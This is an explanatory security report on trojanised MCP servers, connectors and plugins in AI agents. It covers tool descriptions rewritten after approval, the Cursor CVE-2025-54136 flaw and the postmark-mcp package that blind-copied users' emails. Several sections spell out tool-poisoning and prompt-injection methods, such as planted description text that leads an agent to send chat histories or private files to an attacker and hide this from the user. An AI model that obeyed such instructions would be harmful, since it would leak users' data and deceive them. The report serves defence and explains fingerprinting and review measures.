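# Trojanised MCP servers, connectors and plugins: delayed payloads, malicious updates and persistence in AI agents

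## How AI agents load outside tools, and what can change after installation

A large language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when an application turns some of that text into actions, such as querying a database, editing a file or sending a message. Third parties write much of the software that carries out those actions, and it usually connects to the application through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes MCP as the de facto standard for such connections and warns that it has spread faster than its security model has developed. The MCP project's July 2026 release announcement put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

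A trojanised outside component does the job it advertises and also serves an attacker. The difficult case is a component that is clean, or looks clean, when someone checks it and turns malicious later. How far the user can rely on that check afterwards depends on what exactly they installed and who can still change it.

### The parts, with an email tool as the example

Suppose an assistant on a laptop can draft emails but not send them. Its user can add that ability by connecting a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools to a host. The assistant is the host, an AI application, such as Claude Code or Claude Desktop, that runs the model and connects to outside software. Despite its name, an MCP server is often a small program on the same laptop. The host runs a separate client to handle traffic with each server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. Under Model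 Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host controls permissions and consent and keeps the full conversation history. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers.

The email ability can reach the user in several forms. One is an MCP server that a developer has published as a package on a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The user adds a short command to the host's configuration, and the host runs it whenever it starts the server. Often the command invokes a package runner, npx or uvx, which downloads the package and runs it in one step, with no natural pause for anyone to check the code first.

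A mail company may instead run the MCP server on its own machines. The user signs in to the mail account, and from then on the host exchanges messages with the company's service over the internet. This arrangement, called a connector, installs no new program on the laptop.

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. An email skill might explain how the firm writes to its customers and include a script that checks email addresses for typos. A plugin is an installable package that extends the host. It may bundle MCP servers, skills and commands, so one click on a marketplace listing installs all of them.

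### A session, message by message

The current version of the specification carries the date 2026-07-28, and Model Context Protocol has announced the next one for 30 March 2027. Older accounts of MCP, including security guidance from earlier in 2026, describe an opening handshake followed by a long session. The July version removed both, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records. Every request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities. With the email tool attached, a session runs roughly like this:

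1. The host reaches the server. If the server is local, the client launches it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over the program's standard input and output, an arrangement that Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) sets out. If the server is remote, the client sends web requests to the publisher's address. Either way the client may first send an optional request, server/discover, to learn which features the server supports.
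2. The client sends the request tools/list. The server replies with its tool definitions: for each tool a name (send_email), a description ("Send an email from the user's account") and an input format (recipient, subject, body). The reply also carries a cache lifetime, five minutes in the specification's own example.
3. The host places the definitions in the model's context, the body of text from which the model works. They sit there beside the user's messages and the definitions from every other attached server.
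4. The user types "Tell Ann the meeting has moved to Thursday." The model selects send_email and fills in the three fields. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human be able to refuse at this point, and that the host show the tool's inputs before it contacts the server.
5. The client sends tools/call with the tool's name and the filled-in fields. The server's code runs and returns a result ("Message sent"), which the host passes to the model.

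A server's tool list may change over time, and it may depend on the caller's authorisation, so that an account with read-only access gets no sending tool. The list must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. Read literally, the rule about side effects forbids a server from offering one description of send_email at first and another after the tenth call. But a client has no good way to enforce this rule, because a change caused by the tenth call looks the same as a permitted change over time.

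Clients are also not reliably notified of changes. A server that has declared support for change notices should send one, but only subscribed clients receive it. If a server offers no notices, the client relies on the cache lifetime alone, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The design document for that lifetime, also from Model Context Protocol, treats it as an estimate of freshness, since a server may change its list before the time is up. This is reasonable for ordinary use, but it means the text in the model's context can differ from the text the user approved the day before, even if nothing has been installed since.

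### Code that runs and text that the model reads

An MCP server can do harm through its code and through the text it sends to the model. These use different permissions, and a defence against one may do nothing to stop the other.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a local MCP server's code runs with the same privileges as the client that launched it. Unless the host confines it in a sandbox, the email program can read the user's documents and login keys, though it needs neither to send a message. It will usually hold a mail credential too, because local servers should take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program inherits when it starts, as a glossary by the software vendor Zuplo explains. Malicious code in the program can act as soon as the host starts it, before the user types anything and without any action by the model.

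The same guidance recommends sandboxing but does not require it. Hosts that offer one-click setup of local servers, however, must display the exact, complete command and wait for explicit approval. A proposal from Model Context Protocol describes the risk that such a rule addresses, which is that hosts could run commands embedded in a one-click installation that the user had never reviewed. With a package runner, though, the approved command is little more than the name of a package. It contains none of the package's code, so the same command can run different code later.

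The code behind a connector runs on the publisher's machines, with the publisher's permissions, and cannot open files on the user's laptop. It receives everything the model puts into a tool call and has whatever access the user granted at sign-in. For a mail tool, that access may cover the entire mailbox, and every message sent through the tool passes in full through the publisher's code, which is enough for a malicious publisher to read the user's email.

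A tool's description is read by the model as part of its context rather than executed as code. It can still influence what the model does next, and the model acts with whatever permissions the host has given the agent as a whole. An instruction hidden in the description of send_email might lead the agent to open a private file with its file tool and paste the contents into a message, even if the email component has no access to the file. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, uses the term "tool poisoning" for malicious metadata that reaches clients through tools/list. It has separate entries for attacks on the input format, such as hidden parameters or malicious default values, and for instructions planted in the data that a tool retrieves. All three arrive as text, so a scan of the server's code could miss them.

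MCP servers cannot read one another's traffic, but their tool definitions share a single context, so one server's text can affect how the agent uses another server. NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server's tool descriptions led a host to expose WhatsApp messages that only another, trusted server could reach. The Coalition for Secure AI says the security of a deployment depends on where the server's code comes from, where it runs and which resources it can access. For the text a server supplies, that last factor should cover every resource the agent can access.

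Approval prompts offer only limited protection. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a server's text enters the context before anyone calls a tool, so a prompt at the moment of the call comes too late to keep it out. The firm also doubts that a developer working in an unfamiliar language would spot a harmful addition to a plausible command. The Coalition for Secure AI is similarly concerned about people who approve prompts by reflex. A prompt that shows the full inputs does give an attentive user a chance to notice a strange recipient before a message goes out, but malicious code inside the server can add the recipient after the user has clicked "allow".

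Malicious instructions can be harder to spot in a skill than in a tool description, because an agent loads a skill in order to follow its instructions. A sentence such as "before sending, first read the following file" would look out of place in a tool description but can look normal in a skill. Any scripts in the skill's folder run with the command permissions that the host gives its agent.

### Six routes for a later change

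One of MCP's stated design principles is that servers and clients evolve independently. This benefits users because a mail company can fix a bug or add a scheduling tool without users having to reinstall anything. An update channel is any route by which new code or instructions reach an installed component. The table lists the channels that matter for the email assistant.

| Update channel | What happens in the email example | Do files on the user's machine change? |
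|---|---|---|
| New package release | The publisher uploads a new version of the local email server, and the package runner fetches it at a later start | Yes |
| Changed dependency | The email server keeps its version number, but a library that it uses has a new release | Yes, in a package that the user never chose |
| Change on the publisher's server | The mail company edits the code behind its connector | No |
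| Changed tool definition | The reply to tools/list contains a different description of send_email | Not for a connector; for a local server, only if the text comes from its package |
| Changed files behind a marketplace listing | The listing for the email skill stays as it was, while the publisher edits the folder to which it points | Yes, at the next installation or refresh |
| Second stage fetched at run time | The installed code or instructions cause a further download while the agent works | Sometimes; the new material may exist only in memory or in the model's context |

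The channels overlap because a new package release may include a changed tool definition, and a connector's publisher can alter code and definitions at the same time. Someone who steals the publisher's registry password or takes over an abandoned project can use the same channels.

The user's start command determines whether the runner can install new releases. If the command names an exact version, the package is pinned and the runner keeps to that version. A command that asks for the latest version allows the runner to install each new release at a later start, usually without asking the user. Pinning the email server does not by itself pin its dependencies. Packages commonly declare these as ranges ("any version from 2.1 up to 3.0"), and the dependencies have dependencies of their own. A fresh installation may resolve the ranges differently each time, so the code that a pinned server depends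 on can change.

Users of connectors have no version to pin. As Schneider observes in *Why MCP security is different*, the publisher of a remote server controls its reply to tools/list and can change the tool descriptions at any time, with no action from the victim. The NSA paper makes the broader point that a server users already trust can often change its capabilities or data access without fresh approval, and that users tend not to hear of such changes, harmful or benign. That paper predates the July version of the specification, but Model Context Protocol's current page on tools contains no rule requiring a host to ask for approval again when a definition has changed since the user approved it.

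A second stage is the hardest channel to judge from the outside because legitimate programs also fetch things while they run. An email server might download a current list of mail providers. A skill might direct the agent to a web page for the latest house style, and whoever controls that page can then rewrite part of the skill at any time without changing anything in the skill's folder.

Closing every channel also blocks security fixes. A user who freezes the email server and all its dependencies will eventually run code with publicly known vulnerabilities. It is more realistic to have someone review each change before it takes effect, which requires that changes be visible.

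### Dormant from the start, or delivered later

A component can start acting maliciously after review in two ways. It may already contain a dormant payload, meaning malicious code or instructions that do nothing until triggered, perhaps by a date, a number of tool calls or some feature of the machine it runs on. Or it may be harmless when reviewed and receive the malicious part later through an update channel.

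Which defences can work depends on whether the payload is present at installation or delivered later. If a dormant payload is already in the email server's files, a reviewer who reads all of them can in principle find it. A reviewer who only runs the server a few times will probably miss it, because the trigger has not fired. Comparing the files before and after the attack does not help either, because they have not changed. If the payload is delivered later, even the most careful reading of the first version will not find it. Comparing files or definitions will reveal the change, provided that someone makes the comparison and can see the new material.

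A two-stage payload is only partly visible at installation. The small piece of code that downloads and runs further material is present from the start, so a reviewer can find it, but what it will download next month does not exist yet. A sensible reviewer would report the download code itself, even if the file it currently fetches is harmless.

With a connector, the distinction has little practical use to anyone outside the publisher's company. If the tool descriptions later change, the user cannot tell whether a trigger in the old code fired or the publisher installed new code. The code runs on the publisher's machines, so the user can read and compare only the messages exchanged with the connector.

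### Hash, signature, lockfile and attestation

Defences against these attacks repeatedly use four tools from ordinary software security. Each serves a different purpose, but people often assume that one does what another does.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a file or a piece of text. A toy hash could number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiply each letter's number by its position in the text (ignoring spaces), add the results and keep the last two digits. The instruction MAIL ANN gives a sum of 277, so its hash is 77. If someone changes the instruction to MAIL ALL, the sum becomes 251 and the hash 51. A host that stored 77 at the time of approval would detect the change without keeping the original text. The toy hash is useless against an attacker because it has only a hundred possible values, so anyone can find a different text with the same hash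 by hand, such as KBIL ANN, which also gives 77. SHA-256, a real hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal characters, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the stored and fresh hashes match, the content is unchanged for all practical purposes, though it may already have been harmful when it was approved.

A digital signature links a package to the holder of a private key, which is a secret number. The publisher computes a hash of the package and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. This check exposes a file that an outsider swapped on its way to the user, but not a malicious release signed by the publisher or by a thief who has the private key.

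A lockfile records the exact version, and often the hash, of every package in an installation, including transitive dependencies, which are installed only because another dependency needs them. An installer that follows the lockfile fetches those versions, even for dependencies declared as version ranges, and rejects any package whose content does not match a recorded hash. A lockfile protects only installations that use it, and a package runner on a user's laptop does not automatically follow the one in the developer's repository.

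A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package. Developers often publish readable source and the finished package separately, and without an attestation nobody can be sure that the two match. With one, a reviewer who has read the email server's public source has grounds to believe that the package was built from it. However, if an attacker gets malicious code into the source, the resulting package still receives a valid attestation.

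All four work on content that someone can copy and measure. For a local server or a skill, that content is the files, but for a connector it is only the tool definitions and results that the service sends. A host can store the hash of a tool description and compare it at the next tools/list, but it cannot hash the code that will handle the email.

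## Tool descriptions that change after the user has approved them

In the simplest form of tool poisoning, the attacker writes a malicious instruction into a tool's description before anyone installs the server. The developer Simon Willison gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers but also takes a third input, called "sidenote". The tool's description contains instructions for the model to read a private file, put the contents in that field and not mention the file to the user. The tool returns the correct sum, and the attacker receives the file's contents. Someone who read the whole description before approving the tool would have a fair chance of noticing the instructions. An attacker can avoid this by publishing a harmless description and replacing it after the user approves the tool.

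### A fact of the day and a trusted WhatsApp server

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this kind of rug pull. Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, connected two MCP servers to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. One was whatsapp-mcp, which lets an agent list chats and send messages. The user trusts this server, and it works as intended throughout. The other server belongs to the attacker and offers a single tool, get_fact_of_the_day. The attack runs in four steps:

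1. At the first launch, the attacker's server describes its tool as a way to get a random fact of the day. The user sees this description and approves the tool.
2. At the second launch, the server sends a different description under the same tool name. The host accepts it without telling the user.
3. The new description concerns the WhatsApp server. It tells the model to send every outgoing message to a certain phone number, supposedly a proxy that forwards messages to the real recipient. It also tells the model to include the user's recent chats, supposedly so that the proxy can verify who is writing, and to keep all this from the user.
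4. The user asks the agent to send a WhatsApp message. The agent calls the trusted server's send_message tool with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chat history in the message body.

The attack works even if the model never calls the fact tool, because the tool's description is already in the model's context when it composes a call to any other server. The instruction takes effect in a call to whatsapp-mcp, and the stolen messages leave through WhatsApp, so a log of calls to the attacker's server would be empty. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing that server would not help, because the attack relies only on the agent's tendency to follow instructions. Refusing every call to the fact tool would not help either. To stop the attack, the user would have to disconnect the server, or the host would have to keep the new description out of the model's context.

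This makes it hard to judge a server in isolation. The fact tool has no access to anything valuable, so a reviewer who considered only its own permissions would rate it as harmless. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, the protocol's maintainers similarly treat risk as a property of the whole session, because users combine tools from several servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Cursor and Claude Desktop both asked the user to confirm each tool call before the message went out, but this did little to protect the user in the demonstration. The dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, which means little to people who find their friends by name. The message field appeared to contain only a greeting, because the chat history sat far to the right and Cursor's dialog hid the scrollbar. A dialog that showed the whole message would reveal the chat history, but the recipient would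 still be hard to recognise unless the host could match the number against the user's contacts.

Invariant Labs reported that the attack easily extracted the chat history, as long as the agent had already loaded it into its context. The company gave no success rate and did not name the model. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack is possible, but provides little evidence of how often it would succeed, particularly with models released since. The company also noted that an attacker could switch the description for a short period or for selected users only. If the server later restored the harmless text, an investigator would find little evidence of the change unless the host had kept copies of the descriptions it received.

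### An approved entry with a new command

A few months later, researchers at the security company Check Point found a similar weakness in Cursor, this time involving code. A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, which colleagues share through the project's repository. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server and the command's arguments. Cursor asked for approval when it first read an entry. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that Cursor then recorded only the entry's name.

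An attacker could therefore commit an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace the command. When the colleague next synchronised the repository or reopened the project, Cursor ran the new command without an approval prompt. In the researchers' test, the replacement gave them remote access to the victim's machine and ran every time the victim opened the project. Cursor launched the command itself, so the attack did not depend on misleading a model.

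According to the vulnerability record in Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136*, the attacker needed either permission to write to a branch the victim was using, in a repository with an MCP server the victim had already approved, or the ability to write files on the victim's machine. A malicious colleague would qualify, as would someone who had stolen a colleague's account. Intruder lists the severity as 8.8 out of 10, on the assumption that the attacker needs only low privileges and no action by the user, while The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) and the security company Tenable both give 7.2. Tenable also lists the flaw as not exploited before a fix was available.

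Check Point reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a new approval prompt.

In both the WhatsApp demonstration and the Cursor flaw, the host tied the user's consent to a name and kept no record of what the name stood for when the user agreed. Cursor saved an entry's name, and the hosts in the WhatsApp demonstration still trusted get_fact_of_the_day after its description had changed. Names need to stay the same so that updates don't break software, which makes them a poor basis for consent when someone else controls the content behind them.

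Cursor's fix covers the text of the entry, but it would presumably not detect a change to a file that the entry launches. In Check Point's test, the remote-access code was in a separate script. An attacker could get approval for an entry that runs a harmless script, then edit the script without changing the entry. To detect this, the host would also have to check the launched files.

### Microsoft's invoice tool

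Microsoft applied the idea to a company's finance department in guidance that TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* dates to 30 June 2026. A team builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's hosted service for making agents, to help analysts with supplier invoices. The agent can read the company's list of approved suppliers, use Outlook, and connect to an outside MCP server that checks bank details against a reference database. The manager responsible for the service approves this server, but nobody carries out a separate security review.

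A developer later pushes an update to the outside server. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but the description that the model reads now includes, among what look like formatting rules, an instruction to summarise the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach the summary to the next bank-details check, supposedly to prevent fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers the invoices with the analyst's permissions and sends the summary to the server, which the company has already approved. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the summary to the attacker.

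Here, unlike in the WhatsApp demonstration, the agent calls the altered tool, and the data leaves as an extra input. If the approved input format had barred additional fields and the host had enforced this, the attacker would have had to change the format too, or put the summary in an existing text field. That would make the attack slightly harder but not prevent it.

Microsoft uses the term "silent re-trust" for the decisive step, in which a changed description takes effect immediately if the change does not trigger a new approval. The finance department example in its guidance illustrates an attack pattern and does not report an actual incident. Microsoft says that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it withholds details of any affected organisation, so its statement is the only evidence for this claim. Most of the technical controls it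 recommends are its own products, but its organisational advice applies more widely. Microsoft recommends treating a tool description like a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, and requiring the same review before either one changes. It also suggests checking descriptions for commands, since a tool's documentation has little reason to contain them, and enabling only the tools that an agent needs.

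### What the protocol requires and what hosts do

The change notices in the MCP specification pass between programs. A server declares them with the listChanged setting, which Model Context Protocol defined in November 2025 simply as whether the server would send such notices. The July 2026 revision introduced the current form of subscription, in which the client requests notices of particular kinds of change (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

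The notice does not describe the change. In the example from Model Context Protocol, it is a single line with the name of the event, after which the client requests the whole tool list again. The user is not involved in this exchange. A malicious server can also leave listChanged undeclared, or declare it and send no notice, so a client cannot tell from the absence of a notice whether such a server has changed its tools.

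The MCP specification does not require hosts to ask for consent again when a tool's description changes, so each host decides whether to do so. The specification's section on tools recommends that applications show users which tools the model can see. A host that followed this advice closely would display the new description somewhere, but it would not have to point out that the text had changed. Clients must distrust tool annotations, which are optional statements about how a tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. There is no equivalent rule for descriptions, although the model reads those too. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July revision as a whole as moving critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

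SEP-1766, a proposed change to MCP, would help hosts detect altered tools by requiring every server to publish a SHA-256 hash for each tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that inspects MCP traffic, recorded the proposal as open and unmerged on 1 May 2026, and the changelog for the July revision does not list it. Even if the maintainers adopt it, a server that changes a tool's description can publish a matching new hash, so the host would need to have kept the old hash to detect the change by comparing them.

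Hosts respond differently when a server's tool list changes. The code editor Zed reloads the list, and *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification* (Sørnes and Zubiaga) presents this as a convenience because users no longer have to restart a server to get its new tools. Cursor users complain in the forum thread *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session* that the editor ignores change notices during a session. This probably keeps an altered description out until the next start, but in Invariant Labs' demonstration the server switched descriptions at the next start. According to Model Context Protocol, Visual Studio Code and Cursor show a consent dialog for one-click installation of local servers, but that dialog covers only the first installation. Since version 1.3, Cursor has asked for approval again when a server's configuration entry changes, but the entry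 can stay the same while the server sends a new description.

The complaints on the Cursor forum also show why a host might hesitate to freeze a tool list. Some servers offer only a login tool at first and add the user's own tools after sign-in. Others inspect the project and add tools to suit it, or start with one tool that lists what else is available, which saves space in the model's context. Since a list may depend on the caller's authorisation, servers can still use the login pattern in some form. A list that grows because the agent called a particular tool is harder to reconcile with the rule against side effects.

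Hosted platforms could do more about changed descriptions than a program on a laptop, because the operator sits between the publisher and every user. The operator could store each tool definition at review and serve that copy until someone reviewed a new one. Not all of them do, since Microsoft reports that some configurations of its own service let changed descriptions through without a new approval. Microsoft does not say how many other platforms serve only reviewed definitions. The protocol does not require them to, so a customer has to ask each operator.

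### Fingerprinting a definition

The direct remedy is to tie the user's approval to the tool's exact definition. When the user approves a tool, the host stores a hash of its definition. The host computes the hash again each time the server sends its tool list. If the hash has changed, the host withholds the new definition and asks the user for approval again.

The toy hash from the previous section, which keeps the last two digits of a weighted sum of the letters, can illustrate this. Suppose the attacker's tool is named FACT, has the description DAILY FACT and takes no inputs. The host joins these into FACTDAILYFACT, whose weighted sum is 874, so the fingerprint is 74.

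| What happens | Definition the host receives | Sum | Fingerprint | Host's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves the tool | FACT: DAILY FACT | 874 | 74 | Store 74 |
| Next launch, nothing changed | FACT: DAILY FACT | 874 | 74 | Continue |
| Publisher corrects the wording | FACT: DAILY FACTS | 1140 | 40 | Ask again |
| Attacker adds an instruction | FACT: DAILY FACT SEND CHATS | 2571 | 71 | Ask again |
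| Attacker adds an input called CHAT | FACT: DAILY FACT, input CHAT | 1392 | 92 | Ask again |
| A call returns the text "SEND CHATS" | FACT: DAILY FACT | 874 | 74 | Continue |

The tool keeps the name FACT in every row, so a host that compared only names would never ask the user to approve the changes. The fingerprint also has to include the input format. In the fifth row, the tool gains a new field for stolen data, much like the "sidenote" in Willison's example, but a hash of the description alone would stay the same.

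A real implementation would use SHA-256 and handle details that the toy version ignores. The host must put each definition into a standard form before hashing it, because two copies of the same definition may list their fields in a different order. It should also mark where each field begins and ends. The toy hash runs the letters together, so it gives 92 both for an input called CHAT and for a description that ends in the word CHAT.

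The host also has to decide which fields the fingerprint covers. In a design plan for its command-line tool, Assay (2026) limits it to the tool's name, description and input format, plus the server's label where two servers might otherwise offer tools that look identical. An MCP definition can also contain a display title, icons, an output format and annotations. Leaving these out means fewer prompts for the user, but it also lets a server change the annotations describing a tool's behaviour without anyone noticing. This matters if the host uses those annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation.

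PyPI's *mcpseal* page describes a free tool built on the same idea. The tool launches each server in a client's configuration, hashes every tool's name, description and input format, and writes the results to a lock file that a team can keep in its repository. It then edits the configuration to run the servers through a proxy, which checks for changes and blocks execution if it finds any.

The hash check has to happen before the model sees the tool description. A host that let the changed description into the model's context and only refused calls to the changed tool would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because nobody called that tool. Either the host or a proxy between client and server can run the check.

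Fingerprints also produce false alarms, as the third row of the table shows. According to trackr.live's practitioner's guide, *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, most alerts will come from ordinary updates. For example, if a package's maintainer rewords three tool descriptions, a developer who installs the update gets three alerts. Comparing hashes cannot distinguish these edits from an attack. The guide recommends handling changes that coincide with a version update separately, without suppressing them. It also predicts few checks overall, because a host normally lists tools only at the start of a session and after a change notice.

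A prompt that reads only "this tool has changed" would teach people to click through. The host should store the approved text along with its hash and show the old and new versions side by side. In the WhatsApp case, the user would have seen a one-line description of a trivia tool replaced by instructions about phone numbers and chat histories. Most people would probably notice that and stop, though a subtle change to a long technical description would be much easier to miss.

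### What a matching fingerprint does not cover

A fingerprint doesn't protect against text that was already malicious when the user approved it. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) gives the example of a tool description with an instruction to forward the conversation as soon as the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". The instruction may not be triggered for any number of sessions, but the text never changes. Only a review before the first approval could catch it, by a person or by software that checks descriptions for instructions to the model.

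Tool outputs also fall outside the fingerprint, as in the last row of the table. In a second experiment by Invariant Labs, the attacker controlled no server and only sent the victim a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent listed the user's chats, the trusted server returned the message with the others, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. The company found this version somewhat harder to carry out and had to adapt the wording to its surroundings. One explanation it suggests is that models may give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions. A legitimate tool's outputs change with every call, so a host cannot detect injected instructions in them by comparing hashes.

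The server's code can change too, even if its description stays the same. An email tool can still send email as described but start sending copies to someone else. Code can also control when malicious text appears. In the Deadbugz case, the instructions stayed hidden until an agent had made three tool calls.

MCP servers can also offer prompts, which are message templates that a user can insert into a conversation. The client requests prompts through a separate list with its own change notices, so a fingerprint of the tool definitions does not cover them. A host could fingerprint the templates in the same way, if its developers remember to include them. A signed definition would add evidence of who published a change, but the host would still need a rule for when to ask the user.

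### OX Security's criticism and Anthropic's answer

All of this assumes that asking the user is a sound basis for security. That assumption was central to a dispute in April 2026 over how MCP software starts local servers. On 15 April, the security vendor OX Security published a report calling the launch mechanism a systemic flaw. OX found that the official software development kits run any launch command they receive, even if it starts something other than an MCP server. In that case the client reports an error, but only after the command has run.

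OX's researchers first noticed this in GPT Researcher, an application that lets users configure a custom MCP server by supplying a command and its arguments. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, any operating-system command they entered there ran on the machine hosting the application. They traced the behaviour through an adapter made by LangChain to Anthropic's original MCP code. OX also says it ran commands on six live services run by companies with paying customers, and that its work led to ten vulnerability records rated high or critical.

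Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports the vendor OX's own estimate of the exposure: more than 200 open-source projects, over 7,000 publicly reachable servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The 150 million in the headline counts downloads, and one installation can account for many downloads, so it does not measure how many systems an attacker could take over.

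Anthropic and LangChain both told OX that this was expected behaviour. Anthropic said it did not consider the report a valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to OX, Anthropic also called the launch mechanism a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking the commands they pass to it. Anthropic declined to change the protocol but later updated its security policy to advise caution with adapters of this kind. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers could not each be expected to find and fix a weakness in the official kits they trust.

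Anthropic's answer is reasonable for a program on the user's own computer. A mechanism for starting local programs has to run commands, and a user who chooses the command could already run it some other way. Refusing to run anything except a genuine MCP server would not help much, since a malicious program can also be a working MCP server. The Model Context Protocol guidance likewise calls the local connection method "not inherently vulnerable", but warns that it can let an attacker control the whole machine when a separate proxy service launches the servers.

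The answer works less well for an online service like the one OX tested, where a stranger may supply the command that runs on the operator's machine. The user's permission offers no protection if the user is the attacker. The operator has to restrict which commands the service accepts, and OX's findings suggest that many developers had not realised this. A safer default in the official kits, such as a list of permitted commands that developers must edit to allow others, would probably have prevented some of these cases, though it would have been somewhat less convenient.

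Even on a user's own computer, Anthropic's argument depends on the host requesting approval for every change. Before version 1.3, once a user had explicitly approved an entry, Cursor could run a different command under the same name without requesting approval again.

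## postmark-mcp: an update that copied every email

The altered tool descriptions in the previous section came from researchers' demonstrations and a worked example by Microsoft. In September 2025, an ordinary npm update added one line of malicious code to a public package, postmark-mcp, without changing its tool descriptions. Koi, the security company that reported the change, called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

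### A copy under the real name

Postmark is a commercial service that delivers email for other companies' software. It had released an experimental MCP server with four tools: one to send an email, one to send an email from a template, one to list the templates and one to report delivery statistics. Postmark instructed users to download the source code from GitHub, install its dependencies and enter the program's location in their host's configuration.

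On 15 September 2025 the npm account phanpak published a package with the same name, postmark-mcp. Koi found that the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's repository. The copy still listed a Postmark employee as its author, and its description read "Universal Postmark MCP server using official SDK". The code did use Postmark's official software kit, but a hurried reader could easily think the whole package was official.

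Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its server on npm before the incident. Anyone who looked for it there could therefore find only an imitation, which was convenient to use because a package runner could start it with a single command.

An unfamiliar account name was not much of a warning either. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) grouped npm's MCP packages that share a base name and differ only in an added prefix or suffix, and found different developers behind the packages in 80.6% of the 408 groups. The publisher also looked respectable. Koi describes a software engineer in Paris with a real name and legitimate projects on GitHub, and the account had 31 other packages on npm.

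It was briefly unclear whether someone had broken into Postmark. *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, an early version of Snyk's analysis that SnykSec posted on a developer site, reported that Postmark's GitHub repository had just gone offline. Postmark's statement suggests a simpler explanation, that the account that published the malicious version had controlled the npm package from the start.

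### One line in the send function

Version 1.0.16 added a blind copy to outgoing messages. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) includes the full code of the later version 1.0.18, so readers can check how the theft worked without relying on Koi's description. A single email passed through these steps:

1. The server gave the host the definition of its sendEmail tool. The tool had eight inputs, including the recipient, the subject, the text and any attachments. It had no input for copies.
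2. The user asked for an email, and the model filled in the inputs. If the host asked for confirmation, its dialog could show only those inputs.
3. The server's code assembled the message for Postmark and added an address at giftshop.club as a blind-copy recipient.
4. Postmark accepted the message, because it arrived with the user's own access token, and delivered it to both addresses.
5. The server returned a success message with the message's ID, the intended recipient and the subject. The model had no sign that anything else had happened.

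The intended recipient saw nothing unusual, because email programs hide blind-copy addresses from other recipients. Even a user who read every confirmation dialog would have approved the same inputs before and after the update.

A check of the tool definition, such as comparing its fingerprint, would have found no change. According to Snyk, the blind copy was the only notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, and it was in the function that runs after the model calls the tool. A scanner looking for hidden instructions would have had little to examine, because sendEmail had no description beyond short labels on its inputs. Snyk still recommended its own scanner for poisoned descriptions as a precaution, while acknowledging that this attack used a backdoor in the code.

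Even the version number that the server announced to hosts was no help. The code of release 1.0.18 still introduced itself as version 1.0.0.

Network monitoring could also have missed the theft, because the user's machine contacted only Postmark, as an email tool should, and Postmark's machines delivered the copy. Snyk advised companies to block giftshop.club at the edge of their networks, but that would not have stopped this code, which never connected to the domain. A sandbox that let the server reach only Postmark would not have stopped the theft either.

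The best evidence was in customers' own email logs, which Koi, Snyk and Postmark all told users to check. Searching those logs for the giftshop.club address would reveal the copies. Comparing the new release with the previous one, or with Postmark's source on GitHub, would have exposed the added address before installation.

The published code also shows that the package did not copy every email. In version 1.0.18, only the sendEmail tool adds the blind copy, so messages that an agent sent with the separate template tool were not copied. Attachments sent with sendEmail did go to the extra address, because the code places them in the same message.

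### Two clean days

In Koi's report, developers recommend the tool to their teams over fifteen good versions and come to use it in their daily work before an update starts copying their emails. The report warns that a tool can be "completely legitimate for months" and describes a hypothetical company that discovers the copying after months. It doesn't give release dates.

The dates in other accounts rule this out. Snyk dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. The Hacker News also dates the malicious version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Records from ReversingLabs, which scans packages in public registries, support this timeline. A copy of *postmark-mcp v1.0.9* from 29 September lists the release as 14 days old, which dates it to 15 September. *postmark-mcp v1.0.18* lists its release as 12 days old. Both records list the malware report as three days old, so the copies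 probably date from the same day, which would put version 1.0.18 on 17 September.

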